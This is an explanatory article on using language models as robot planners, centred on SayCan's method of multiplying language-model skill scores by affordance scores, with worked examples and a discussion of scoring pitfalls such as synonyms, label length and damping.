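# Robot planning with language models: scoring a fixed skill library versus generating free-form steps

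## Language models as planners for robots

A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict how a piece of writing continues. Since about 2022, roboticists have used language models as planners. A person gives a robot an instruction in ordinary language, and the model turns it into a sequence of short steps for the robot to carry out. A separate program or trained network, called the controller, turns each step into movements of the arm, gripper and wheels.

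Some planners rate every skill on a fixed list of what the robot can do and choose the highest-rated one, while others generate each step as free-form text. The method affects which tasks a robot can attempt and how it fails.

### Planner and controller

The planner usually passes short steps to the controller. A skill is a behaviour the robot can already perform, such as picking up a sponge or driving to the table. Controllers learn skills from recordings of robots, which are expensive to make. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) describes SayCan, a planner for a one-armed kitchen robot. The robot's controller learned mainly from 68,000 demonstrations, which operators recorded over eleven months by steering ten robots. Such demonstrations show a robot how to grip a can, but they contain very little about what people want when they have just spilled one. The web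 text used to train a language model contains a great deal about this. Separating the planner from the controller lets each learn from the data that suits it.

Ahn and colleagues also tested the controller without the planner. They gave it each of their 101 test instructions directly, and it completed none, not even those that needed a single skill, such as "Let go of the coke can". Some of these failures were due to wording. When the researchers replaced each instruction with the closest command, or sequence of commands, that the controller knew, it completed 60% of the single-skill requests but still none of the others.

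Controllers have since become much better. Many are now vision-language-action models, networks that take images and text and output robot movements, and they can follow far more varied wording. Hu, Shridhar and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies*, tested at Google DeepMind whether such a controller still gains from a planner above it. On short simulated tasks, success was 69.6% with or without a simple planner. The planner raised success from 25.3% to 40.6% on tasks that chain several skills together, and from 50.9% to 66.5% on tasks with indirect instructions. A more careful design reached 67.1% and 80.9% on those two groups, but it used contact data that only a simulator can supply. On a real two-armed robot sorting fruit onto plates, the controller alone placed 3 of 15 fruits correctly, compared with 9 with the simple planner and 12 with the careful design,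 which ran without the contact data. There were only five trials, but the ordering matches the simulation.

Hu and colleagues give two reasons for the gap. Most training recordings are short, so controllers generalise badly to long tasks. Also, training a vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images) to output movements often damages its reasoning. They concede that a perfect controller would hardly need a planner, since it could carry out any instruction directly. But they expect a controller that is reliable on short commands and weak on long ones, and a separate planner is still useful for that kind of controller.

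Speed is another reason to separate the planner from the controller. Large models are slow and costly to run, while a gripper closing on a cup needs constant correction. In the loop that Hu and colleagues describe, the planner reads the instruction and the current camera image and writes one command. The controller then moves the robot until a stopping rule applies, such as a timer or a check that the command has succeeded, and the planner takes over again. Letting the controller run for four to eight seconds at a time reduced performance only slightly in their tests. In the system described in *Native Video-Action Pretraining for Generalizable Robot Control* (2026), the planner instead runs in the background about twice a second, and the controller picks up the latest subtask whenever it begins a new chunk of movement. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) write in their survey of the field,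 *Physical AI*, that slow planning and fast correction can coexist in one robot as long as their outputs stay consistent.

The planner can send the lower level something other than text. *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions* (2026) lists systems whose planners pass down a sketched trajectory or a series of target positions. The advantage of text is that pretrained language models already produce it and people can read it.

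### Scoring a text and sampling one

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a whole text follows from the chain rule of probability. For a text $W$ made of tokens $w_1, \dots, w_n$ that follows a prompt $x$,

$$p(W \mid x) = \prod_{j=1}^{n} p(w_j \mid x, w_1, \dots, w_{j-1}).$$

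In a hypothetical example, a model prompted about a spill might give "find" a probability of 0.5, then "a" 0.6, then "sponge" 0.2. The probability of "find a sponge" is then 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.06. If the model gives "vacuum" a probability of 0.01 after "find a", then "find a vacuum" has a probability of 0.003, which makes it one twentieth as likely as "find a sponge".

A program can use these probabilities to sample new text or score existing text, without retraining the model. To sample, it draws one token according to the probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again, repeating until the text ends. Chatbots write this way, and nobody has to know the possible outputs beforehand. To score, the program gives the model a finished text and multiplies the probabilities the model assigns to its tokens, without generating any text. The program can score several candidates this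 way and choose the one with the highest score.

The two methods also differ in how much computation they need. *From Understanding to Generation* (2025), which compares ways of testing language models, counts one run of the model for each candidate text under scoring and one run for each token under generation. Ahn and colleagues list 551 skills for their robot. Scoring all of them would take 551 runs for each step of a plan, although the runs are independent and can happen in parallel. Generating "pick up the sponge" takes a few runs, one after another, regardless of how many skills the robot has.

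Scoring also requires access to the model's probabilities. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, note that many commercial interfaces do not expose them, which pushes evaluators towards generated answers. A robot builder using such an interface would face the same restriction.

Scoring a fixed list of skills has the advantage that a program can use the answer directly. Biderman and colleagues point out that many differently worded sentences can express the same idea, and that the best automatic tools for recognising this are themselves language models. Scoring avoids this problem because the answer must be one of the listed texts, so software can look up the matching skill. If the model instead writes "grab something absorbent", something else has to work out which object and which movement that means.

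Scoring and free-form generation are often used together. In *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners*, Huang, Abbeel and colleagues (2022) sampled several complete free-form plans from a model and kept the one with the highest average log probability per token.

### Value functions as success probabilities

A language model scores a skill from text alone, so a skill can score well even when the object it needs is in another room. SayCan gets its information about the room from a value function. Value functions come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards.

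A policy is a rule that picks a movement for each situation the robot may be in, and a situation is called a state. The value of a state is the total reward the robot can expect, on average, if it starts there and follows the policy. Suppose the policy is for picking up a sponge, and the reward is 1 at the end of an attempt that succeeds and 0 at the end of one that fails. Each attempt then earns either 1 or 0, and the average is

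$$V(s) = 1 \cdot P(\text{success} \mid s) + 0 \cdot P(\text{failure} \mid s) = P(\text{success} \mid s).$$

If seven in ten attempts from a given state succeed, the value of that state is 0.7. *When Do Skills Help Reinforcement Learning?* (2024) states that maximising expected reward in training likewise means maximising the probability of success, when the only reward is for reaching the goal and delay is not penalised.

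The condition about delay matters because reinforcement learning often discounts later rewards, multiplying them by a factor slightly below 1 for each step of waiting. With a factor of 0.9, a skill that always succeeds but takes ten steps has a value of 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.35. Without discounting, a skill that fails about two times in three has nearly the same value, so the value alone can't distinguish a slow skill from an unreliable one.

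*Value Function Spaces* (Shah, Xu and colleagues, 2021) describes a robot with eight skills at a desk with two blocks and a drawer, and replaces the camera image with eight values, one for each skill. The values for picking up the blocks are high while the blocks are within reach, and the value for opening the drawer rises once the robot has opened it. The values should not change with the colour of the desk or with objects irrelevant to the skills. Roboticists have borrowed the word affordance from psychology, where it means what an environment allows a creature to do. An affordance score estimates the chance that a given skill will succeed from the robot's present state.

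A skill's predicted chance of success is only an estimate, and it applies to a particular policy. For picking up objects, Ahn and colleagues took the values from a policy trained by reinforcement learning but controlled the arm with one trained by imitation, because it succeeded more often. The values were therefore estimates of success for a policy that was not moving the arm. The team also had to rescale the raw values before using them as probabilities.

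### The spilled drink

Ahn and colleagues open with an example of why a planner needs more than a language model. A user tells the kitchen robot, "I spilled my drink, can you help?" *Towards Helpful Robots* (Ichter and Hausman, 2022) reports that, when used alone, OpenAI's GPT-3 produced "You could try using a vacuum cleaner" and Google's FLAN produced an apology for the spill.

Both replies are passable as conversation but useless as instructions for this robot. The kitchen may not have a vacuum cleaner, and even if it does, the robot may have no skill for using one. Everyday Robots, the company that worked with Google on the system, makes the same distinction with the example of a request for a snack. In that example, the language model has no information about which snacks are in the drawer or what the robot can lift, which includes a banana but not a large watermelon. Tying the planner's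 text to what is in the scene and what the robot can do is called grounding.

For the spill, SayCan planned to find a sponge, pick it up, bring it to the user and stop. Every step is a skill the robot has. The skills that Ahn and colleagues describe include moving around, handling objects, and opening and closing drawers, but not wiping, so the plan leaves the wiping to the user, who may have hoped the robot would do it.

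### Two designs

In the scoring design, engineers first write a skill library, and the planner can choose only skills on that list. Each skill has a label, a short text such as "pick up the sponge". At every step, the language model scores each label as a continuation of the user's request and the steps taken so far. SayCan weights each score by the skill's affordance score, then chooses the skill with the highest result. The robot performs that skill, the program adds its label to the text, and the scoring repeats until the chosen label is "done".

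In the free-form design, the language model writes the next step, or a whole plan, in its own words instead of choosing from a fixed list. Huang and colleagues gave their model one example task with its steps, then the name of a new task, and the model wrote the steps for it. However, a machine may not be able to act on the wording. Their simulated household accepted only commands in a set format, and the model wrote steps like "microwave the chocolate milk", which contains neither an action nor an object that the software recognised. One remedy is to replace each written step with the permitted command closest in meaning. Another is to give the sentence to a controller that has learned to act on ordinary language, as Hu and colleagues do.

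### Selected or generated, with or without the scene

Accounts of the two designs often run together two choices that are independent of each other. One is whether the planner selects its text from a list or generates it. The other is whether any information about the scene affects the outcome. SayCan selects and uses the scene, and the free-form planner of Huang and colleagues did neither, so it is easy to credit the list with what the scene information achieved. Systems exist for all four combinations:

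| | No scene information | Scene information |
|---|---|---|
| **Text selected from a list** | SayCan with its affordance scores switched off, a test by Ahn and colleagues | SayCan as designed |
| **Text generated** | The planner of Huang and colleagues | The planners of Hu and colleagues, which receive camera images |

For the spill, a planner that selects skills without seeing the kitchen would never propose a vacuum cleaner, but it could well choose "pick up the sponge" when the only sponge is in another room. With affordance scores, that skill would rate poorly and the planner could choose a different one. A planner that generates steps without seeing the kitchen suggests the vacuum cleaner. With a camera image, it might write "wipe the puddle next to the blue cup with the paper towel", which fits the scene very well, but the controller may still be unable to carry it out.

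Limiting the planner to a fixed list of skills rules out actions the robot has never learned, while information about the scene helps rule out actions that will not work at the moment.

Scene information can also enter at different points in planning. In SayCan, the language model receives none of it. A separate network processes the camera image, and its score for each skill is combined with the language model's score only at the end. The planners of Hu and colleagues receive the image before they generate any text. In a variant of SayCan, Ahn and colleagues added a list of the objects present to the prompt, had the model write a short explanation of the request, and then scored the skill labels with that explanation included, so generated text guided the choice of skill. *Hierarchical Vision Language Action Model Using Success and Failure Demonstrations* (2025) applies the idea of an affordance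 score to a newer kind of system, which compares several candidate subgoals by their estimated probability of success.

Ahn and colleagues compare SayCan with a version without affordance scores, which differs only in lacking information about the scene. They also compare it with a baseline that generates free-form steps and then matches each one to the nearest skill. That baseline has no affordance scores either, so a gap between it and SayCan could come from the free-form wording, the missing information about the kitchen, or both.

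## How SayCan scores a fixed set of skills

SayCan, designed by Ahn and colleagues, chooses one skill at a time. In each round, it multiplies the language model's score for each skill's label by that skill's affordance score. The robot carries out the skill with the largest product, and SayCan appends that skill's label to the text before choosing again. It repeats this until "done" has the largest product.

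The text is written as a conversation in which the user asks "How would you bring me a coke can?" and the robot's answer begins "I would: 1." In the first round, the model scores each label as a continuation of that opening. If the program selects "find a coke can", it adds that label to the answer, writes "2." after it, and has the model score the whole list again.

The program looks only one skill ahead, and the robot carries out each skill before the program chooses the next, so the robot starts moving without a complete plan. The affordance scores are updated every round from the robot's current state, but the language model works only from the list of labels, and the program adds a label whether or not the skill succeeded. If the gripper misses the can, the text still lists "pick up the coke can" as a step, and the model scores the next step as if the robot held the can. Ahn and colleagues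 acknowledge that feedback reaches the system only through the value functions, and they point to later work that adds success reports and scene descriptions to the text.

SayCan uses a language model that wasn't trained on data from the robot. The April 2022 version by Ahn and colleagues used FLAN, and the August 2022 version replaced it with PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. The swap was possible because the controller processes skill labels with a separate, smaller text encoder, so it doesn't depend on which model does the planning.

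### Why the two scores are multiplied

SayCan needs the probability that a skill, if the robot tries it now, will make progress on the instruction. An attempt either succeeds or fails, so this probability has two parts:

$$P(\text{progress}) = P(\text{success})\,P(\text{progress} \mid \text{success}) + P(\text{failure})\,P(\text{progress} \mid \text{failure}).$$

Ahn and colleagues assume that a failed skill makes no progress, which removes everything after the plus sign. They also assume that a successful skill makes progress with a probability given by the language model's score for its label. For an instruction $i$, a state $s$ and a label $\ell$, this leaves

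$$p(\text{progress} \mid i, s, \ell) \propto p(\text{skill succeeds} \mid s, \ell)\; p(\ell \mid i).$$

After the first round, the language model's score also depends on the labels already in the text. The sign $\propto$ means "proportional to". Proportionality is enough because the program only has to find the largest product, and multiplying every skill's score by the same constant does not change which product is largest.

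Multiplying the language and affordance scores works better than adding them because a skill then has to do reasonably well on both to win. Suppose a useful skill has a language score of 0.4 and an affordance score of 0.5, while a useless but easy one has scores of 0.001 and 1.0. Adding the scores favors the useless skill by 1.001 to 0.9, while multiplying them favors the useful one by 0.2 to 0.001. Multiplying also rules out any skill with an affordance score of zero, whatever its language score.

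The assumption that a failed skill makes no progress is often reasonable. A gripper that closes next to a sponge usually leaves the sponge where it was. But a failed grasp can also push a can off the counter, which makes the task harder, and a drawer that opens halfway may count as a failure even though it leaves less to do. The formula gives all these outcomes a value of zero. It therefore treats a skill whose failure wastes a few seconds the same as one whose failure breaks a glass, as long as both are equally likely to succeed. For a robot that handles fragile or dangerous things, the formula would need a separate term for the harm a failure causes.

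The other, stronger assumption is that the probability of a piece of text can be used as the probability that a skill is the right one.

### One round with invented numbers

Suppose a user has spilled a drink and asks for something to clean it up. The robot is beside a Coke can, and the sponge is on a counter ten metres away. The scores below are invented, and the table shows only four labels.

| Skill label | Language score | Affordance score | Product |
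|---|---|---|---|
| "pick up the sponge" | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.020 |
| "find a sponge" | 0.30 | 0.90 | **0.270** |
| "done" | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.025 |
| "pick up the coke can" | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.040 |

"Pick up the sponge" has the highest language score. It is a sensible step, but the sponge is out of reach. The language score of "find a sponge" is only three quarters as high, but its affordance score is eighteen times as high, so its combined score is much higher.

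The affordance scores alone would also rank "find a sponge" first here, but only narrowly ahead of "pick up the coke can". The ranking would be the same if the user had asked for a drink, because affordance scores don't depend on the request.

Once the robot has driven to the counter, the sponge is within reach and the affordance score for picking it up rises. "Pick up the sponge" is also an even more natural continuation of the text now that step 1 is "find a sponge". The robot picks it up in the next round. Ahn and colleagues show a similar real case on their project page. The language model gave its highest score to picking up the sponge, but the affordance scores changed the choice to "find a sponge".

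### Where the affordance scores came from

When Ahn and colleagues tested their robot on 101 instructions, it used a learned estimate of the chance of success only for picking up objects. The team wrote rules for the other skills.

| Skill labels | What moves the robot | Affordance score |
|---|---|---|
| "pick up the ..." | A policy learned by imitation | clamp((*v* − 0.2) / 0.3, 0, 1), where *v* is a learned value |
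| "go to the ...", "find a ..." | A conventional navigation program | clamp((100 − *d*) / 100, 0, 1), where *d* is the distance in metres |
| "put down the ..." | A scripted arm movement | 1.0 |
| "done" | Nothing | 0.1 |

Here, clamp(*x*, 0, 1) means that results below 0 become 0 and results above 1 become 1.

For picking skills, the value *v* comes from a network trained by reinforcement learning in a simulated kitchen. A second network made the simulated images look more like real photographs, so that the value network would also work with the robot's camera. Given an image, a skill label and a possible movement, the value network estimates the chance that the skill will succeed. The program searches for the movement with the highest estimate and uses that estimate as *v*.

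These raw values did not behave like probabilities. They were generally lowest when a pick was impossible and highest when it succeeded, so the team rescaled the range from 0.2 to 0.5 to run from 0 to 1. A raw value of 0.35 becomes an affordance score of 0.5. In the invented round, the distant sponge's score of 0.05 corresponds to a raw value of 0.215, and the Coke can's 0.8 to 0.44. Any pick with a raw value of 0.2 or less scores 0, which makes its combined score 0 whatever its language score, and any pick at 0.5 or above scores 1.

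The team set these limits by trial and error. Stretching the range makes the scores more usable, but it does not ensure that picks with a score of 0.7 succeed seven times in ten. Ensuring that would require comparing the scores with the results of real attempts.

**Navigation.** SayCan assumes that the locations of objects are known, so "find a sponge" means driving to stored coordinates rather than searching. The affordance score falls steadily with distance, from 1 at the target to 0 at a hundred metres. A sponge ten metres away scores 0.9, as in the invented round, and one five metres away scores 0.95. Inside a kitchen, then, nearly every destination scores close to 1. The score slightly favours nearby places but does not estimate whether the robot will get there, so a chair blocking the way would not change it.

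The distance formula gives "go to the table" the highest possible score when the robot is already at the table, because the distance is zero. Ahn and colleagues therefore added logic that prevents the robot from repeating a skill it has already completed.

**Placing.** The paper's parameter list gives every "put down" skill an affordance score of 1.0, although another passage describes a score based on the gripper's state. The team explains the fixed value by saying that language is enough to establish that placing follows picking. With that value, only the language model's score can keep the robot from trying to put down something it isn't holding. The team suggests that a proper affordance function for placing could improve the system.

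SayCan gives "done" an affordance score of 0.1 so that the robot stops when no other skill is feasible. The low score also makes stopping early less likely, because "done" needs a language score more than nine times as high to beat a navigation skill with an affordance score of 0.9. In the invented round, an affordance score of 1 would have given "done" a product of 0.25, almost enough to end the task before the robot had moved. Ahn and colleagues report that in one test with two sodas, the affordance scores kept the robot going after it had delivered the first can, when it might otherwise have stopped.

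SayCan ranks all kinds of skills together, even though their affordance scores, which all fall between 0 and 1, don't measure the same thing. The score for a pick depends on the camera image, while a nearby destination gets about 0.95 and a "put down" automatically gets 1.0. If "pick up the sponge" has a language score of 0.4 and an affordance score of 0.7, its product is 0.28, so "put down the sponge" beats it with a language score of only 0.3.

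This loose arrangement lets engineers add a skill without training a value function for it. Ahn and colleagues also released a simulated tabletop version in which the policy for moving blocks and bowls has no value function, and an object detector provides the affordance scores instead.

### The skill library and its training data

Ahn and colleagues propose 551 skills in seven families, covering 17 objects. The skills include picking up, placing and rearranging objects, knocking them over, standing them upright, opening and closing drawers, and driving to named places. Most come from pairing a few verbs with many objects, so "pick up the apple" and "pick up the sponge" count as two skills.

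The planner used far fewer of these skills in the main tests. The team left out "move object near object" and "knock object over" because long tasks rarely call for them, and drawer opening because it was not yet reliable enough. They also left out "place upright", which makes sense for a water bottle but not for a bag of chips. Instead, they used the scripted "put down" movement, which lowers the arm until the gripper touches a surface and then opens the gripper.

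That left picking, placing and navigation, with 15 objects and five locations: two counters, a table, a trash can and the user. If each object has three labels, for finding it, picking it up and putting it down, the list comes to about fifty labels, including the locations and "done". By this rough count, the planner was probably choosing from about a tenth of the 551 skills.

A single network handles all the learned manipulation skills and takes the skill's label as an input. It controls the arm and gripper, shifts and turns the robot's base, and decides when to stop. Operators recorded 68,000 demonstrations for training it, using virtual-reality controllers to make the robot's arm copy their hand movements. The robots also made 276,000 attempts on their own, using earlier versions of the policies, and the team added 12,000 successful ones to the training data. A recorded attempt counted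 as successful if at least two of three people judged that it had succeeded. The team discarded recordings in which the robot hit something or disturbed other objects, or in which the skill was impossible or already complete.

Training the policy on these recordings took about 27 hours on 16 of Google's specialised chips. Training the value network took about 100 hours on 16 chips, plus 3,000 ordinary processors to run simulated attempts and another 3,000 to compute training targets. Its training favoured data in which each skill succeeded about half the time. The value network also needed full-size camera images, whereas the policy worked well enough at half the resolution.

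The library grew slowly. From April 2021 to publication, the team went from testing one instruction to hundreds, over 366 evaluations on real robots. Each new policy had to outperform earlier ones in a mock kitchen before the team tested it in the real kitchen and then added it to SayCan. Adding a skill to the planner's list takes only a new label, an affordance function and an example for the prompt, but making the skill work takes much longer.

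### The prompt

The language model also needs examples of the plan format. The prompt begins with the robot saying it works in an office kitchen, followed by example requests, each with a numbered list of steps ending in "done". Some examples mention a microwave and a sink, which were not among the five test locations, but this does no harm because the planner can only choose from the fixed list of skill labels.

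Testing different prompts on a real robot would have been slow, so Ahn and colleagues built a text-only simulator. For each of 50 instructions with a known solution, it produces affordance scores consistent with that solution and plausible scores for other skills as distractions. The team then varied the number of examples in the prompt and checked whether SayCan found the solution.

| Examples in the prompt | Correct plans, "done" not required | Correct plans, "done" required | Difference in percentage points |
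|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52% | 10% | 42 |
| 1 | 74% | 64% | 10 |
| 2 | 76% | 68% | 8 |
| 4 | 84% | 82% | 2 |
| 8 | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| 17 | 88% | 88% | 0 |

Without examples, SayCan found the right skills about half the time (52%, although the paper's text gives 54%), but it rarely stopped when it should. Going from no examples to 17 added 78 percentage points when the plan had to end in "done" but only 36 when it didn't, so more than half of the improvement came from stopping at the right time. With four examples, most of the remaining errors were in the longest tasks.

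Each instruction counts for two percentage points, so the drop from 82% to 80% between four and eight examples is a difference of one instruction. The affordance scores come from the known solution, which makes this test easier than planning from a camera image. The results mainly show the effect of the prompt and are weak evidence of how well the robot would do in a kitchen.

The wording of the prompt and the skill labels also mattered. Numbering the steps worked better than joining them with "and then", and so did putting each step on its own line. If too many examples involved apples, the scores for apples were off in later plans. A misspelled label, or one with "a" where "an" belongs, could also cause problems, because the language model scores the label as text and errors make that text less likely. Errors in users' requests matter less because the model takes the requests as input and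 doesn't score them.

### Generating an explanation before scoring

The basic version of SayCan has trouble with negation, such as a request for a snack that isn't an apple. To deal with this, Ahn and colleagues borrowed chain-of-thought prompting, in which a language model writes out some reasoning before it answers.

In the variant of SayCan that uses it, the model's explanation of the request becomes part of the text that the skill labels continue. If $e$ is the explanation and $h$ is the list of steps so far, the robot carries out the skill with the largest value of

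$$p(\text{skill succeeds} \mid s, \ell)\; p(\ell \mid i, e, h).$$

One user asked for a fruit-flavoured drink without caffeine. The model's explanation restated the two conditions and named the lime soda. Having "lime soda" in the text made skill labels containing those words much more likely continuations, and the robot's plan was to find the lime soda, pick it up, bring it to the user and put it down. Another user complained that a snack was too small and asked for something more filling, and the explanation named the multigrain chips.

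This combines the two designs. The model works out what the user wants in free-form text, where it can weigh several conditions at once, but the fixed list of skills still determines what the robot can do. An explanation that recommended a vacuum cleaner could change the ranking of the labels but could not add a vacuuming skill to the list.

The explanation can still lead to a wrong plan. If it names the wrong drink, it raises the scores of the wrong labels, and the affordance scores won't correct the mistake as long as that drink is within reach. The steps also don't have to agree with the explanation. In one of the prompt's examples, the user asks the robot to put the kettle chips "here". The explanation mentions bringing the chips to the user, but the only step before "done" is to put them down.

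The evidence for this variant is thin because Ahn and colleagues describe a few successful cases, give no success rate, and changed several parts of the prompt at once. Besides the explanations, the new prompt lists fifteen objects and six locations in the scene, and one of its seven examples is itself a request with a negation, for something that isn't a fruit. The explanations may well be what helped, but separating their effect from that of the object list and the new examples would require testing the same prompt without the explanations.

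## What the language model's score measures

SayCan treats the probability of a skill's label as the probability that the skill is the right next step. But a language model learns in training only which text is likely to come next. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) point out in *Surface Form Competition* that such models capture what people are likely to write, which is not the same as what is plausible.

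The probability a language model assigns to a skill's label is related to how useful the skill is for the request. After a request to clean up a spill, "find a sponge" is more probable than "find an apple" mostly because sponges are useful for spills. But the probability also depends on how common the label's wording is, how long the label is and what else the prompt contains.

The score also differs from usefulness because several skills can be useful at once, while the probabilities of competing texts can't add up to more than 1. Suppose a user asks for any soda, and a Coke, a Sprite and a Pepsi are on the counter. Finding any of them would be right, but the three labels have to share the probability and might get 0.2 each. The mismatch is often harmless because SayCan needs only the ranking to be correct, but here a wrong label with a probability of 0.25 would rank above all three.

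### Synonyms outside the list

People can express one idea in many strings of words, which linguists call surface forms. A language model divides its probability among all of them, including those that are not on the robot's list. Holtzman and colleagues call this surface form competition. In their example, the model has to choose what a person should use to submerge himself in water. The correct option is "whirlpool bath", but the model gives much of the probability to "bathtub", which is not an option.

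The same can happen to a robot. Suppose a user says "I spilled my coke, can you help?" and the model gives these invented probabilities to the first step:

| Continuation | On the robot's list? | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| "get a cloth" | No | 0.30 |
| "fetch a rag" | No | 0.20 |
| "find a coke can" | Yes | 0.12 |
| "find a sponge" | Yes | 0.10 |
| All other skill labels | Yes | 0.03 |
| All other texts | No | 0.25 |

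All three wiping steps serve the same purpose for this user, even though a cloth is not a sponge, and their combined probability is 0.60. But the program scores only the listed labels, so it ranks "find a coke can" first. If both objects are equally easy to reach, the robot fetches a Coke.

Holtzman and colleagues correct for this by dividing each option's probability by the probability it would have without the question. For a label $\ell$ and a prompt $x$, the corrected score is

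$$\frac{P(\ell \mid x)}{P(\ell \mid x_{\text{domain}})},$$

where $x_{\text{domain}}$ is a short neutral text that sets up the same kind of answer. For a robot it could be "I would: 1." with no request before it. The logarithm of this ratio is the pointwise mutual information between the prompt and the label, a measure of how much more likely one makes the other. If "find a coke can" has a probability of 0.03 without the request and "find a sponge" has 0.005, their ratios are 4 and 20, and the sponge wins.

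By Bayes' rule, ranking labels by this ratio is the same as ranking them by how probable the request is given the label. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues, 2023) observes that an option answering many different questions therefore gets an artificially low score. "Go to the table" is a step in many plans, so the correction could lower its score even when it is the right step.

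Wiegreffe and colleagues also worked out when synonyms can matter at all. Add up the probabilities of the listed options and subtract the total from 1. What remains is the most that unlisted synonyms could hold. If it is smaller than the gap between the two best options, then

$$1 - \sum_{\ell} P(\ell \mid x) < P(\ell_{\text{best}} \mid x) - P(\ell_{\text{second}} \mid x),$$

and returning every synonym's share to its option could not change the choice. (This assumes that no option is the beginning of another.) In the table above, 0.75 lies outside the list and the gap is 0.02, so synonyms can easily decide the outcome. If the listed labels instead held 0.95 of the probability, with 0.60 on the sponge and 0.25 on the Coke, they could not.

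An engineer can raise the total probability the model gives to the listed skills by putting examples in the prompt, as SayCan does, or by showing the model the options. Wiegreffe and colleagues tried both methods with six models on three sets of multiple-choice questions. When models trained to follow instructions saw the options and two examples, synonyms could have affected at most 5% of their answers.

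Showing the options greatly increased the probability that models assigned to them, but it did not always improve accuracy. It substantially lowered the accuracy of some models trained only to predict text, including OPT 30B and a smaller version of GPT-3. A model can learn from the prompt which answers are allowed without getting better at picking the right one. Correcting by division helped when the model had not seen the options, but generally hurt the models that benefited from seeing them. For a planner built on a recent instruction-following model, listing the skills in the prompt therefore looks like the better remedy, provided someone checks the resulting plans.

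### Long labels

The probability of a label is the product of its tokens' probabilities, none of which exceeds 1. If every token has a probability of 0.8, a three-token label scores 0.8<sup>3</sup>, or 0.51, and a six-token label scores 0.8<sup>6</sup>, or 0.26. The longer label gets about half the score, even though its tokens are just as probable.

The penalty for a longer label is smaller when the extra tokens are predictable. After "pick", the word "up" is almost certain, so it barely lowers the score. The score drops most when a label contains several words that the model could not have predicted, such as the brand and flavour of a snack.

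A common remedy is length normalisation, which averages the logarithms of the token probabilities. For a label with $n$ tokens $w_1, \dots, w_n$, the score is

$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \log p(w_j \mid x, w_1, \dots, w_{j-1}).$$

This amounts to replacing the label's probability $p$ with $p^{1/n}$. Both labels in the example then score 0.8.

Averaging has the opposite weakness, because predictable words can raise a label's score. Suppose the three tokens of "find a sponge" have probabilities of 0.4, 0.9 and 0.5. The product is 0.18 and the normalised score is 0.565. In "pick up the bag of rice chips", suppose "pick" has a probability of 0.2, "bag" has 0.1 and the other five words are practically certain. The product is 0.02, but the normalised score is 0.572. The second label is nine times less likely but scores slightly higher, because the five predictable words raise its average without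 being evidence that the user wants chips.

Holtzman and colleagues compared the scoring rules on the largest GPT-3 model, without examples in the prompt. Four of their question sets show how much the best rule depends on the material:

| Question set | Raw probability | Length-normalised | Divided by neutral-prompt probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (science) | 33.2% | 43.8% | **58.0%** |
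| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 61.0% | 57.4% | **66.7%** |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | **73.5%** | 67.0% | 63.3% |
| HellaSwag (continuing a passage) | 57.6% | **77.2%** | 53.5% |

Division did best on most of the question sets tested, but on HellaSwag it was nearly 24 percentage points behind length normalisation. These tests didn't involve robots, but they show that the same model can look much better or worse at choosing depending on how a program uses its probabilities. A planner's scoring rule therefore needs testing on the robot's own labels.

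### Small changes in wording

A misspelling or a wrong article in a label can greatly lower its score, because it changes a factor in the product. If "apple" has a probability of 0.1 after "find an" but 0.001 after "find a", the label "find a apple" scores about a hundred times lower than it should, though it triggers the same movement. Correct but unusual names can also score too low. Holtzman and colleagues give the example of a question about the most populous country in North America. GPT-3 scores "USA" above "Canada", but if the option reads "U.S. of A.", it scores "Canada" higher.

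Variations in the request do less harm than variations in the labels. When Ahn and colleagues gave SayCan requests in Chinese, French and Spanish, it planned almost as well as in English. The spelling of labels is a manageable problem because engineers write the labels once and can correct them. Dividing by the neutral-prompt probability should also cancel much of the effect of an odd spelling, since it lowers the label's probability with or without the request.

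Effects of the surrounding text are harder to remove. As the plan grows, it can distort the scores, much as an overused object in the prompt's examples does. Agia's doctoral thesis, *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), reports that some planners, including a version of SayCan, fell into loops, repeating skills that were feasible but no longer useful. It attributes the loops to recency bias, a tendency of language models to favour what appeared recently in the prompt. SayCan adds every chosen label to the text, which would raise that label's score at later steps under this bias. SayCan's rule against repeating a completed skill would stop the simplest loops, but not one in which the robot keeps picking up a can and putting it down again.

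### When one score outweighs the other

Even when the language model ranks the labels correctly, multiplying its probabilities by the affordance scores can cause problems. The probabilities often differ by factors of a hundred or more, while the affordance scores of two feasible skills rarely differ by more than a factor of ten. The choice of skill then depends almost entirely on the language probabilities, unless an affordance score is close to zero.

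Agia's team ran into this problem while building Text2Motion, a planner that checks whether a whole sequence of skills is physically feasible. The language model proposed five candidate skills, and the program turned their log probabilities into scores with a softmax, a function that converts a list of numbers into positive values that add up to 1. This produced a winner-takes-all effect, in which the planner passed over highly feasible skills because their log probabilities were marginally lower than another skill's. The team damped the softmax with a coefficient $\beta$ and found that 0.3 worked well.

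The usual way to apply such a coefficient is to multiply each log probability by $\beta$ before the softmax. This ranks skills by

$$p(\text{skill succeeds} \mid s, \ell)\; p(\ell \mid i)^{\beta}.$$

With $\beta = 1$ this is SayCan's rule, and with $\beta = 0$ the language model has no influence. With $\beta = 0.3$, a tenfold difference in language scores becomes about twofold, and a hundredfold difference about fourfold. For example, suppose two skills have language scores of 0.90 and 0.09 and affordance scores of 0.2 and 0.9. With $\beta = 1$, the products are 0.18 and 0.08, so the robot attempts the first skill, which fails four times in five. With $\beta = 0.3$, they are 0.19 and 0.44, so it attempts the second, which is feasible.

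Damping corrected an overconfident language model if the second skill was a reasonable step, but if that skill was useless, damping sent the robot to do something easy and pointless. The coefficient reduces how much the model's ranking counts but cannot correct a wrong one. The value of 0.3 comes from experiments first published in 2023, with an older OpenAI model and four tabletop skills (picking, placing, pulling and pushing), so there is little reason to expect it to suit another robot.

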